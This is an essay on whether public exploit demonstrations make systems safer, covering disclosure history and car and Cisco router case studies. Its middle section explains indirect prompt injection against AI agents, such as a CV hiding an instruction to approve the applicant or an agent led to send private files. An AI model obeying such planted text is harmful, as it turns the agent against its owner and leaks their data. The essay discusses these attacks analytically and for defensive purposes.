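# Do public exploit demonstrations make AI agents safer or mainly teach attackers?

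## Exploit demonstrations, disclosure and AI agents: the basic ideas

A public exploit demonstration uses a talk, video, article or code to show publicly that an attack on a product works. Security researchers have given such demonstrations since the 1990s, at conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON in Las Vegas, on mailing lists and on their own websites. They have attacked operating systems, network equipment and cars, including a Jeep that two researchers controlled remotely in 2015. More recently they have attacked AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. People who give demonstrations usually argue that publicity makes the maker fix the product, while critics object that it teaches criminals how to attack it. The same demonstration can do both, and security people have argued for more than thirty years about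 which effect matters more.

### From a flaw to an installed repair

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. For example, a flaw in a photo viewer might let a specially made picture start other programs on the computer that opens it. The flaw may do no harm for years. A working way to use it is called an exploit. A proof of concept is an exploit built to show that a vulnerability is real. A researcher who wants to convince the photo viewer's maker would normally build a harmless one, such as a picture that only opens the calculator.

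The researcher sends the picture to the vendor, the company or project that makes the viewer and can repair it. The vendor's engineers trace the fault and write a patch, a change to the product that removes or blocks the vulnerability. They also have to check that the patch breaks nothing else, which is one reason researchers and vendors disagree over how long a fix should take. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) says that for a company of Microsoft's size, even a 1% failure rate in testing could cause trouble for millions of customers.

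The vulnerability then needs a name. A CVE is the public identifier given to a recorded vulnerability, and either the CVE Project at MITRE, a non-profit organisation, or an authorised body (often the vendor itself) assigns it. The number has a practical use. Many companies run scanning tools that look for unpatched programs on their networks, and those tools rely on databases that rely in turn on CVEs. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* therefore warns vendors against "silent" fixes, which users are much less likely to install because nobody has told them there was a problem. (CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and vendors since 1988.)

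The photo viewer is still unsafe on every computer whose owner has not installed the patch. An attack on a vulnerability before it is publicly known is a zero-day attack, and one that comes afterwards is an n-day attack. N-day attacks can continue long after the vendor has released a patch. How long depends a good deal on the kind of product. With an online service, the vendor can often make a server-side fix, a repair on its own computers that reaches all users at once. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes many internet-connected devices as far harder to fix, since they may need new firmware or even physical replacement.

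Real reports are often less orderly than this. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen reproduce one researcher's log of a flaw in a product from the software company CyberLink in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities* (2020). The researcher found the flaw on 10 October 2011 and wrote to the company the next day. CyberLink replied at once and asked for a proof of concept. It updated the product on 9 November, but the proof of concept still worked, which shows that an update may not fix the flaw. A month later, having heard nothing more, the researcher published the proof of concept. Because the log comes from a database of published exploits, we can't tell from it how often private reports lead to a fix without a public exploit.

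### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and secrecy

The CyberLink researcher went to the vendor before going public. This is roughly coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. An embargo is the period in which those who know about the flaw agree to keep quiet. Full disclosure means publishing the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Indefinite secrecy means never telling the public about the flaw.

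At the end of the 1980s, one compromise between secrecy and full publication was to share details of flaws only with a vetted group. *Security mailing list* (Gorsuch, 1989) offered Unix administrators early warning of serious flaws if they could prove who they were. An email from a machine's own administrator account was not enough proof, because such accounts were so easy to break into. Gorsuch did not believe in security through obscurity, but did not want to give attack methods to the whole world either.

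Scott Chasin opened the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993. Anyone could read it, and anyone could post to it until he began moderating it in June 1995. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs* (2022), describe it as a major hub of the full-disclosure movement, where hackers and university system administrators both posted. Many of them disliked the vague official advisories and argued that the underground already knew the attacks, so publication let administrators catch up and check their own machines. Opponents thought publication armed attackers and put pressure on vendors that amounted to extortion.

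About a year after the list began, subscribers were proposing a compromise. John DiMarco suggested "time-lapsed full disclosure", in which the flaw and the patch are released together and the exploitation details follow some weeks later. Myrto (1994) agreed in *Re: In reply to comments about new policy*, and wanted to tell the vendor first, then give the public an outline, and then give the public the full details.

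The hacker known as rain forest puppy (2000) wrote down his own disclosure practice in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* after vendors complained that researchers had never given them a chance. Its second version gave a vendor five working days to reply. As Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* explains, the vendor only had to establish communication in that time, though people sometimes mistake this for a deadline for the patch. In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. But CERT/CC (2000) declined to distribute exploits, judging that far more people suffer from their malicious use than benefit from having them.

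Vendors generally wanted private reporting and more restraint. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), then manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed published instructions for helping people write that year's computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. Culp argued that an administrator doesn't need to understand an attack to install a patch, just as a patient doesn't need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. That seems right when a patch exists, but the argument is weaker when there is none and the administrator has to decide whether the danger justifies switching something off.

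The best-known defence of full disclosure is economic. Schneier (2007) argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* that a vulnerability hurts a program's users much more than the company that sold it, so the company has little reason to spend money on a repair until it gets bad publicity. Vendors used to ignore private reports, and when researchers announced flaws without details, vendors called them theoretical. Schneier accepted that giving the vendor a head start was sensible, but only while full disclosure remained a credible threat. In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, Ranum (2007) looked back on the same decade and saw free marketing for security companies, a grey market in exploits and little change in the rate of new vulnerabilities. Both argued from long experience and offered no measurements.

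The head start still became normal practice, at first under the name "responsible disclosure". Microsoft replaced that name with "coordinated disclosure" in 2010 because people could not agree on what was responsible. The company also allowed publication before a patch when attacks were already under way.

Vendors may keep a vulnerability secret indefinitely because they fear bad press or want to protect trade secrets, and finders may do so in the hope that attackers will never notice it, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*. Around 1998 and 1999, a group of hackers calling themselves the Anti-Sec movement also set out to end full disclosure. Secrecy is vulnerable to rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw. There is little data on how secrecy turns out because the cases are hidden. CERT/CC accepts that a flaw that endangers lives may have to stay private for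 a long time, but only while there is no sign that attackers know of it.

### AI agents and prompt injection

All of these arrangements assume a vendor who can remove the flaw once it knows about it. With AI agents that assumption is shakier.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Developers make an agent by connecting such a model to tools. For example, an agent's owner might ask it to read the morning's email and enter any appointments in a calendar. Software around the model then combines the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the text of the emails, some of which come from people the owner has never met. The model receives all of this text through the same channel.

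Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text sits in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, document or email, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a system that scores job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat the sentence as an instruction rather than as part of the CV.

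Databases once had a problem that looks much the same, called SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website enters text in an ordinary form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers fixed this by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the visitor's entry as a command. Nobody has a comparable fix for language models, because the model has no firm internal distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner, mark outside text as such, or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but David C argues that they try to impose a distinction the technology does not have, and that it may never be possible to prevent attacks completely.

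The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its tools. One that can only write summaries will produce a bad summary, but one with access to email and files may send private documents to a stranger. David C advises developers to plan for an attacker who controls every tool the agent has, and to set limits outside the model. For example, an agent should not have access to sensitive tools while it is reading a stranger's email.

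A vendor may "patch" an agent by taking away a tool, requiring the owner's approval before the agent sends anything, or blocking the specific attack a researcher demonstrated. If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, the change can reach every user at once, which is a big advantage over the photo viewer. But the model's underlying weakness remains, and if the vendor has blocked only the demonstrated attack, a differently worded one may get through.

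Private reporting is also less settled here. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers did not know where to send a report. When a flaw affected models from several companies, they had to notify each company separately because recipients do not pass reports on by default. Some researchers post their findings on social media, which is understandable given these difficulties.

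### Detail, timing and audience

The word "demonstration" hides three choices: how much detail the researcher shows, whether a fix exists yet, and who sees it.

A researcher may show only that an attack succeeds, describe which safeguard failed, or publish an exploit that anyone can download and run. An attacker who watches a video learns that an attack is possible and perhaps where to look, but still has to do most of the work. A downloadable exploit can remove much of that work. But a demonstration with very little detail may be of little use to anyone. At Black Hat in 2006, David Maynor and Jon Ellch played a video in which they took control of an Apple laptop through a wireless card in less than a minute, but declined to name the card. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, passed on an essay's complaint that everyone who used that card was now supposedly at risk and that nobody could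 tell who they were.

Timing matters because an exploit is far more dangerous to users who have no patch to install. SC Media cites PrintNightmare, a Windows vulnerability for which researchers published a proof of concept in 2021, before Microsoft had a working patch. Emergency measures followed around the world. If the researchers had published a month after a working patch, they would have put at risk only users who had not installed it, though there can still be many of them.

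A researcher can give different audiences different information. Gorsuch's list gave a lot of detail to a few vetted people, while CERT/CC's 2000 policy gave everyone a description without an exploit. A researcher can also send the vendor a complete exploit, give makers of security software enough to recognise the attack, and show the public a video. But an audience seldom stays small for long once a conference puts its recordings online.

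### Shorter exposure and more attacks

A demonstration may shorten the time each user is exposed, which lasts until a working fix is in place. It can prompt the vendor to write a patch sooner, or prompt users to install one that is already available. CERT/CC believes that knowing a vulnerability exists is often the main reason people install patches.

The same demonstration may also raise the rate of attack through attacker uptake, which is when real attackers use a technique because somebody published it. Attacks that would have happened anyway do not count. An attacker who already had the exploit learns nothing from the talk and can no longer use it on systems once they are patched. These cases are difficult to tell apart in practice. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla found no good evidence that embarrassment makes vendors produce safer software, and remarked that data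 on exploitation after disclosure was rare. The main exception he cited was work by Browne and colleagues, in which the total number of exploitations grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, attacks come fastest at the beginning, when many users have yet to install a patch.

Either effect can outweigh the other, because the harm depends roughly on the rate of attack multiplied by how long the attacks continue. If a vendor has not acted on a private report for a year but could repair its service in a day, a video without code may well end a long exposure with little added harm. But a downloadable exploit for a device that nobody can update may bring new attacks without shortening the exposure, unless the owners are willing to unplug the device.

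## How car-hacking demonstrations forced repairs

In 2010, carmakers usually had no way to send software repairs to cars already on the road. Over the next five years, researchers hacked cars from General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, and varied widely in how much they publicly disclosed about their methods. The companies' responses varied just as widely, though publicity explains only part of the difference.

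### General Motors, warned in private

In the spring of 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego warned General Motors (GM) about a flaw in OnStar, the dashboard computer that connects its vehicles to a phone network. *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (Cluley, 2015) reports that the flaw affected millions of cars and trucks. A remote attacker could track a vehicle, slam on its brakes at high speed or disable them. The team told GM and federal regulators but did not publicise the flaw widely, according to the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015).

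The team's 2010 paper showed that someone connected to a car's internal network could stop the engine or interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that a person with that access could simply cut a cable. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues accepted that the criticism was fair and showed that an attacker could do the same remotely. Neither paper named the car or explained the attack in detail, because the researchers wanted to prevent copying, according to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*. When they demonstrated the attack for television, they covered the car's name with masking tape.

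Techdirt's *It Only Took GM Five Years To Patch Dangerous Vulnerability* doubted that the tape hid much. That is about half right, since two other car researchers knew the manufacturer but not the model. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) still believed that the car was a Chevrolet Malibu, when it was a Chevrolet Impala.

GM first tried to fix the problem in 2011, working with the phone company Verizon to stop OnStar computers from connecting to anything except GM's own servers. Softpedia reports that this failed. Business Insider dates the complete fix to late 2014 and Softpedia to early 2015, so the usual figure of five years is rounded up slightly.

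Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, said carmakers lacked the systems for responding to flaws and sending out updates that software companies took for granted. The researchers did not blame the delay on negligence. GM had to develop a way to update its cars over the air before it could finish the repairs. But secrecy also meant that GM faced fewer consequences for the delay. Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015) observed that the academics had put less pressure on the industry by not naming the manufacturer.

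Karl Koscher, a member of the team, at first thought publicity would do little good because the industry was not ready to issue a quick fix. After watching GM for almost five years, he came to favour going public. His original reason is still partly valid. Publicity in 2010 might have made GM build its update system sooner, but that would still have taken time, and meanwhile anyone able to reconstruct the attack would have had millions of cars to try it on.

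### A wired attack on a Ford and a Toyota

Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, took nearly the opposite approach. With a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, they set out to make car research easier for newcomers. In 2013 they connected a laptop by cable to a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius. They made the cars brake suddenly at high speed and took over the steering.

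Valasek and Miller held back very little. They released their paper, code and tools, according to International Business Times' *Car Hacking White Paper Released By DARPA-Funded Researchers*, and they say they also published the exact messages they had sent to the cars' computers. Other researchers began using the tools, and the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used them for its own tests.

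The carmakers were unimpressed, and no recall followed. Toyota said that it and the rest of the industry concentrated on preventing remote wireless attacks, and added, "We believe our systems are robust and secure." Miller and Valasek had needed a cable, but the academics had shown two years earlier that a stranger could get into a car's network from a distance. The two men had deliberately started from that result and asked what an intruder could do next.

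This complicates Schneier's argument that vendors call a flaw theoretical when researchers withhold the details. The carmakers called the danger unrealistic even though the details were public, down to the individual messages. Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* that he and Valasek decided to demonstrate a remote attack because the manufacturers had dismissed one that needed physical access.

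### The Jeep, January 2014 to August 2015

The pair compared the designs of many cars to choose a target. They settled on the 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it had many outside connections, a simple internal network and plenty of computer-controlled features, and because they could afford it.

Fiat Chrysler already knew about part of the problem. FCA US (2015), the company's American arm, later gave NHTSA a chronology that begins in January 2014, when an outside firm tested the radio used in the Jeep and other models. The firm found that the radio would accept commands from unidentified sources, because a communications port had been left open by mistake and the radio's firewall let in almost anything. The supplier began work on improvements immediately. Fiat Chrysler built them into new 2015 models from July 2014, but offered nothing to people who had bought a 2013 or 2014 model until a year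 later, in July 2015.

Miller and Valasek first wrote to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014 about an exposed service in the radio. In March 2015 they told the company that they could use the radio to send commands to the rest of the car. They also said they would present their findings at Black Hat and DEF CON in August, which gave the company about five months' notice. In May they reported that they could reach the radio over the mobile phone network, so an attacker no longer had to be near the car.

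Fiat Chrysler told NHTSA about the flaw on 15 July. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, notes that this was 18 months after the outside test. Carmakers must notify the agency within five days of discovering a flaw that poses an unreasonable safety risk, but Fiat Chrysler maintained that the radio had no safety defect. The company said it contacted NHTSA after the researchers told it they planned to go public, and that it had not known exactly how the attack worked until July.

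The company released a software update the next day. Owners could install it themselves from a USB drive, which took up to 45 minutes with the car parked, or have a dealer do it for free. In *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack*, Levin (2015) pointed out that the company told owners about improved security but didn't mention that hackers had been able to control the car.

WIRED published its story on 21 July. Its reporter, Andy Greenberg, had driven the Jeep along an interstate near St. Louis while Miller and Valasek worked from laptops in a basement miles away. They turned up the radio and the air conditioning, then disabled the transmission, which slowed the Jeep to a crawl in traffic. They could also disable the brakes and, in some circumstances, control the steering.

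NHTSA asked for a safety recall on the same day. We can't credit the article alone, since the researchers' own report had reached the agency on 20 July (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2015). Krisher (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*, reports that the company first said it would contact the owners of 471,000 vehicles, and that the wider recall came at the regulators' urging.

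Meanwhile Sprint, the phone company that connected the cars, blocked the route the researchers had used. It finished a trial in one market on 22 July and extended the block nationwide on 23 July, according to Fiat Chrysler's chronology, though Valasek and Miller give the date as 24 July. Owners did not have to do anything. On 24 July Fiat Chrysler announced the recall of about 1.4 million vehicles, which Claims Journal calls the first prompted by cybersecurity concerns. The company still denied there was a defect and said it was acting out of "an abundance of caution".

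Fiat Chrysler released the update five days before the WIRED story, so the story cannot have caused it. The approaching Black Hat talk is a likelier reason, since owners of older cars had waited 18 months for a repair and then received one three weeks before the conference. The story and the regulator made the company try harder to get the repair installed. Rash (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler Auto Recall Highlights Rising Fears About IoT Hacking*, describes how national television coverage turned an available update into a recall. Fiat Chrysler wrote in its blog post *Unhacking the hack* (FCA US, 2015) that a recall would make more owners aware of the software and speed up its spread.

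The company was also in a weak position to refuse. Within days it agreed to a $105 million penalty over its handling of earlier recalls unrelated to hacking. A manufacturer with a better record and better relations with NHTSA might have argued for longer.

Even with a recall and a USB drive in the post, installation took time. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the number of vehicles dealt with at each stage, including those that turned out to need no repair:

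| Date of report | Vehicles dealt with | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

More than 800,000 vehicles still lacked the update three months after the story. Sprint's block protected them from distant attackers within days. After that, an attacker had to be within about 30 metres, and the vehicle's owner had to subscribe to its wireless hotspot. FCA US estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) that about 3% of owners did.

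Miller and Valasek gave their Black Hat talk in early August, after both the update and the block. Beforehand, Levin had written that they would publish the code, while The Verge Today's *New vulnerability lets attackers hijack Chrysler vehicles remotely* had reported that they would withhold crucial details so that nobody could use the attack on a large scale. They published a paper of more than 90 pages that traced the attack from the radio to the brakes and steering. A skilled reader could learn a great deal from it, but by then the attack no longer worked from a long distance.

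### The highway test and the "how-to" complaint

Many people who admired the research were appalled by the test drive. *Wired Jeep hack* (Hackett, 2015) collected their reactions, including one from a viewer who had apparently called the police. Miller said his team had done the test as safely as they could. Robert Graham, a security researcher, thought the risk was small and the benefits very large. Hackett disagreed about the risk and suggested that a deserted car park or a test track would have been enough.

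Hackett seems right. The makers had dismissed the 2013 attack because it needed a cable, and a remote attack on a closed track would have answered that objection just as well. Other drivers on the interstate had not agreed to take part. The highway made the footage more dramatic, which may have brought some of the attention that followed, but researchers should not endanger strangers to convince a company to take such risks seriously.

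Fiat Chrysler said that it appreciated the researchers' work but could under no circumstances condone releasing "how-to information" that might help people break into its vehicles. Costa-Roberts (2015) reports in *Fiat Chrysler announces recall after hackers gain control of moving car* that the researchers published so that other experts could check their work and drivers would start complaining to carmakers. Levin adds that they hoped manufacturers would learn from the publication how to block such attacks.

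Fiat Chrysler's complaint would have been much stronger in March, when every affected car was open to attack. By August, the remaining risk was mainly that the paper might teach attackers about other cars, or help those close to a car that still lacked the update. The company also said that unauthorised manipulation of a vehicle was a crime. Miller did not take this as a threat, since he and Valasek had attacked a car they owned. Fiat Chrysler did not seek a court order of the kind Cisco had sought over a Black Hat talk ten years earlier.

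### Whether anyone copied the Jeep attack

Nobody has confirmed a malicious copycat attack. NHTSA's investigators looked for one and reviewed 30 complaints and field reports in which owners suspected hacking. Their closing summary, reproduced in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, shows that 26 of the 30 arrived after the WIRED story. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported stalled engines and one reported sudden acceleration, but none described the steering and braking effects the researchers had shown. Complaints probably rose because owners were worried after reading that a misbehaving radio might mean their car had been hacked.

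In October 2015, NHTSA (2015) also told a government advisory board that no real-world incident had affected a critical safety system. Federal auditors found that such attacks were hard to carry out and had been reported only in research settings, according to The Hill's *GAO*. The US government's March 2016 warning to drivers about remote attacks, IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, illustrated the danger with a researchers' demonstration.

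This evidence is weakened by the fact that investigators might well have missed a quiet attack. A Senate report had found that only two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to a hacking attack. Investigators would have been more likely to notice a wave of cars losing their brakes.

An attacker would also have needed a lot of skill. Miller and Valasek were experts, and they spent many months on the Jeep. According to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*, Miller broke the radio several times and took the car back to his dealer, saying only that the screen had gone black. The finished attack did not require anyone to touch the victim's car. Fiat Chrysler said that the attack required prolonged physical access to a vehicle, but that was true only of the preparation, for which an attacker could buy a Jeep. It is also not obvious how a criminal would have made money from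 the attack.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

Many Kia and Hyundai cars sold in the United States up to the early 2020s had no electronic immobiliser, a device that keeps the engine from starting unless it recognises the key. Thieves could break into these cars and start them with very little skill. They had to be physically at the car, and the method involved no remote hacking.

Thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose sharply in Milwaukee in 2021, and in 2022 videos on TikTok and YouTube spread the method nationwide. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers fund, found that immobilisers were standard on only 26% of the two brands' models from 2015, compared with 96% for other makers. It later reported that theft claims for the two brands were more than ten times as common in the first half of 2023 as in the first half of 2020. NHTSA linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight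 deaths by February 2023.

Attackers copied this method on a large scale. Some of the increase in thefts would have happened without the videos, because thieves in Milwaukee already knew the method before it became famous. But the spread to city after city is hard to explain without them. The people who posted the videos were not researchers seeking a repair and did not warn the companies, so the episode is poor evidence about coordinated disclosure. It is better evidence of what can happen when a publicly demonstrated attack takes no expertise to copy, works on millions of cars and lets the person who copies it steal one.

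In February 2023 the two companies began offering a free software update that requires the key to be in the ignition before the car will start and makes the alarm sound for longer. About 8.3 million vehicles needed the update, and owners had to take them to a dealer to get it. The Institute reported in 2024 that cars with the software had 53% fewer theft claims than similar cars without it, and 64% fewer claims for whole-vehicle theft. The software's effect may be a little smaller than those figures suggest, because owners who get the update may also be more careful about where they park. The repair still clearly helped, but it came many months after the theft method became popular.

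### Recall powers, central blocks and the skill to copy

NHTSA had the power to seek a recall in all of these cases but pressed for one only over the Jeep. The academics had told both GM and federal regulators about GM's flaw, and the company still took nearly five years to fix it. In 2023 state attorneys general asked NHTSA to order a recall of the Kias and Hyundais. The agency declined, in part because federal rules did not require an immobiliser and the harm came from criminals. A regulator's power to demand repairs is of little use to owners if the regulator doesn't consider the flaw a safety defect. The Jeep demonstration made it much easier for NHTSA to do so, because the public had just watched a stranger disable a moving car.

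NHTSA also helped after the recall by asking whether Harman, the radio supplier, had sold the vulnerable equipment to others. Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley had bought similar radios, but Krisher (2016), in *Feds*, reports that investigators found safety systems in those cars that would stop the attack. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one model can seldom check a whole industry this way. Fiat Chrysler itself added 7,810 Jeep Renegades to the recall in August 2015. Even so, GAO's *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016) concluded that NHTSA's parent, the Department of Transportation, still had to define its role in responding to a real attack.

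Sprint's block probably did more to protect Jeep owners in the first weeks than the recall did. It was possible because the design happened to route every remote attacker through Sprint's network. GM and Verizon had tried something similar in 2011 and failed, so a central point of control doesn't guarantee protection, but it can be very fast when it works. GM had needed almost five years to repair the computers inside its cars, but when it learned on 29 July 2015 that a researcher had found a flaw in its OnStar phone app, it repaired its server by the next morning. Later that day it found and fixed a related problem in the iPhone version.

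The Kias and Hyundais had no such central point, and anyone could copy the thefts. The Jeep attack was hard to copy, offered little profit and stopped working at long range before the full paper came out. Any of these three facts could explain why no copy has come to light, but because they all applied at once, we can't tell which mattered most. The case also doesn't show that Miller and Valasek could safely have published the paper in March. These cases are too few to show how much publicity speeds up repairs on average, which would take statistical studies of patch speed.

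Carmakers became better at making repairs. UCSD CNS's *Stefan Savage Addresses Auto Security Vulnerabilities at USENIX Enigma Conference* reports that by January 2016 Savage was predicting that every manufacturer either had a remote update system or would soon announce one, because going without had become too costly. Such a system would avoid the need for recalls that rely on posting USB drives to 1.4 million people.

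## What happened when Cisco tried to stop a Black Hat talk

Fiat Chrysler disliked the Jeep talk but let it go ahead. In July 2005, Cisco tried to stop a talk at the same conference. Michael Lynn, a 24-year-old researcher, was about to show that an attacker could take control of a Cisco router, a machine that passes data between networks. Cisco made most of the routers at the core of the internet. It sent people to tear Lynn's slides out of the conference book, and when he spoke anyway, Cisco and his former employer sued him. He settled within a day, but copies of the slides soon spread online.

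### Lynn's work at Internet Security Systems

Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), an Atlanta company that sold network protection. He described the project to Zetter (2005) in *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb*. On 26 January 2005, Cisco announced a flaw that could make its routers restart. ISS asked for details so that it could protect its customers, and Cisco refused. Lynn's managers then told him to reverse-engineer the routers' operating system, IOS, by taking the finished program apart to work out how it functioned.

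Lynn found a different flaw, which Cisco had discovered about two weeks earlier. According to Lynn, when ISS reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a router, Cisco said this was impossible and accused ISS of lying.

Cisco had some reason for confidence, because its routers constantly checked their memory for corruption and restarted if they found any. As Cisco (2005) explained in a later advisory, an attack of this type would therefore usually only crash the router. Lynn got past that safeguard. Some experts at Black Hat said they had never doubted that somebody could, but The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005) reports that the prevailing belief was that nobody could. Lynn considered that belief dangerous, because operators who thought their routers were safe seldom installed updates.

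On 14 June two Cisco employees came to Atlanta and watched the attack work. ISS had submitted the talk to Black Hat itself. Lynn said that Cisco became nervous only when it saw the talk listed on the conference website, and that for a while the plan was for someone from Cisco to join him on stage.

Lynn also said that ISS managers wanted to give the working exploit to the company's sales engineers and testers, partly because it would hurt Cisco. He resigned over this about a month before the conference, and came back when ISS let him decide who could have the exploit. We have only Lynn's word for most of this.

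### The torn pages, the talk and the lawsuit

Cisco asked Lynn to wait until the following year, when a new version of IOS would be ready. ISS told him to cut the reverse engineering from his talk or cancel the talk, then withdrew it on Monday 25 July. An ISS spokeswoman said the research "wasn't quite complete" (Zetter, 2005, *Cisco Security Hole a Whopper*). With Black Hat's permission, people working for Cisco ripped the slides out of the printed conference book. The Register reported that they removed ten pages, while eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005) reported about 20. Both could be right if they removed ten sheets printed on both sides.

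Lynn told ISS and the organisers that he would comply, but later admitted he had deceived them. On Wednesday the organisers introduced him as speaking on another subject, and the audience booed. He then asked who wanted to hear about Cisco, announced that he had quit his job and gave the original talk. He took over his own router in less than a minute but hid the steps from the audience.

Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat in a federal court in California the same day, alleging copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract (eWeek, *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages*, 2005). According to Lynn's lawyer (Granick, *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'*, 2005), ISS claimed copyright in the slides, and Cisco claimed it in the fragments of IOS code in them. Cisco also argued that Lynn had obtained its secrets improperly, because its software licence forbade reverse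 engineering.

The parties settled on Thursday 28 July, and the judge entered a permanent injunction that they had all agreed to. Lynn and Black Hat promised not to distribute the presentation, the video or the code. Lynn also had to surrender his research materials, name anyone he had given the information to, and stay silent about it at DEF CON that weekend. He could still study Cisco products lawfully.

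The parties agreed to the order, so no court decided whether Cisco's claims were sound. Granick, who calls herself "clearly partisan", thought the claims were weak because California's trade secret law expressly treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn something. But she told The Register that Lynn was unemployed and Cisco had "a gazillion dollars". The settlement mostly required things he was willing to do anyway.

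In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco objected that Lynn and Black Hat had gone outside the industry's usual disclosure procedures, and that Lynn had revealed "illegally obtained proprietary information". It did not object to him finding a flaw. Cisco and ISS had prepared another talk, which would have covered the flaw without code or pointers that might help an attacker, and they complained that Black Hat had refused to let them give it. Granick understood Black Hat's position to be that the slot belonged to Lynn and not to the company whose product he was discussing.

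It was reasonable to offer a talk without code. But Lynn had already hidden the steps of his attack, and other researchers who saw his talk agreed that building a working exploit from it would take a lot of work. Cisco's claim that the reverse engineering was illegal is also hard to reconcile with the fact that ISS, its partner in the lawsuit, had ordered it. Black Hat's founder, Moss (2005), pointed out in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* that Cisco never made that claim against ISS. Lynn's deception of the organisers is harder to defend, although he probably wouldn't have been allowed to speak if he had been honest.

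The government's reaction was mixed. Lynn said that officials took him aside after the talk to thank him, and that US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, asked for his help with national strategy. But hours after the settlement, two FBI agents arrived at the conference to ask about his presentation. Nobody had charged him by August, when Granick (2005) described the investigation in *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'*. Juniper Networks, Cisco's main rival in routers, hired him later that year.

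Cisco and ISS dropped their case against Black Hat only after collecting and wiping its copies of the material. Moss announced the dismissal on 9 November. The injunction remained in force, but he said he could not have violated it because Black Hat had nothing left to distribute.

### Whether Cisco had already fixed the flaw

Cisco had fixed the flaw before the talk. Lynn said that the company had patched it in April and had stopped offering the vulnerable version for download, though in a later interview he said the fix had come about six months earlier. Cisco did not dispute that the flaw was fixed. In a release quoted in Schneier's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, it said that Lynn had disclosed no new vulnerability and had only explored ways to exploit known ones further.

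Customers had heard much less about it. Cisco published its advisory on the flaw on 29 July, two days after the talk. CERT/CC warns vendors against this kind of silent fix, and Lynn's main complaint was that Cisco had not told customers why they needed to upgrade. Cisco replied that it generally waits until customers have enough information to judge their risk. That rule is sensible for a flaw with no patch, but it doesn't explain why Cisco stayed silent for months after releasing one.

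The advisory also shows that the danger was narrower than Lynn's phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" suggested. Cisco (2005) wrote that an attacker had to be on the same local network as the router and the router had to be set up for IPv6, a newer form of internet addressing that few networks then used. CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco IOS vulnerable to DoS or arbitrary code execution* (2005) gives the same limits. Nobody could have used this flaw alone to bring down the internet remotely. Lynn was more worried about other flaws of the same type, and about the coming version of IOS, which he believed would let a single exploit work on many routers. A few days after the talk, he conceded that things were not as bad as people probably thought.

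Cisco took longer to address the wider weakness. On 2 November it released versions of IOS with extra checks that made this type of takeover harder, and said the changes came from continued research related to the July demonstration. Naraine (2005), in *Cisco Patches Black Hat IOS Flaw*, called it a comprehensive fix, but Cisco said only that the checks should reduce the possibility of such attacks.

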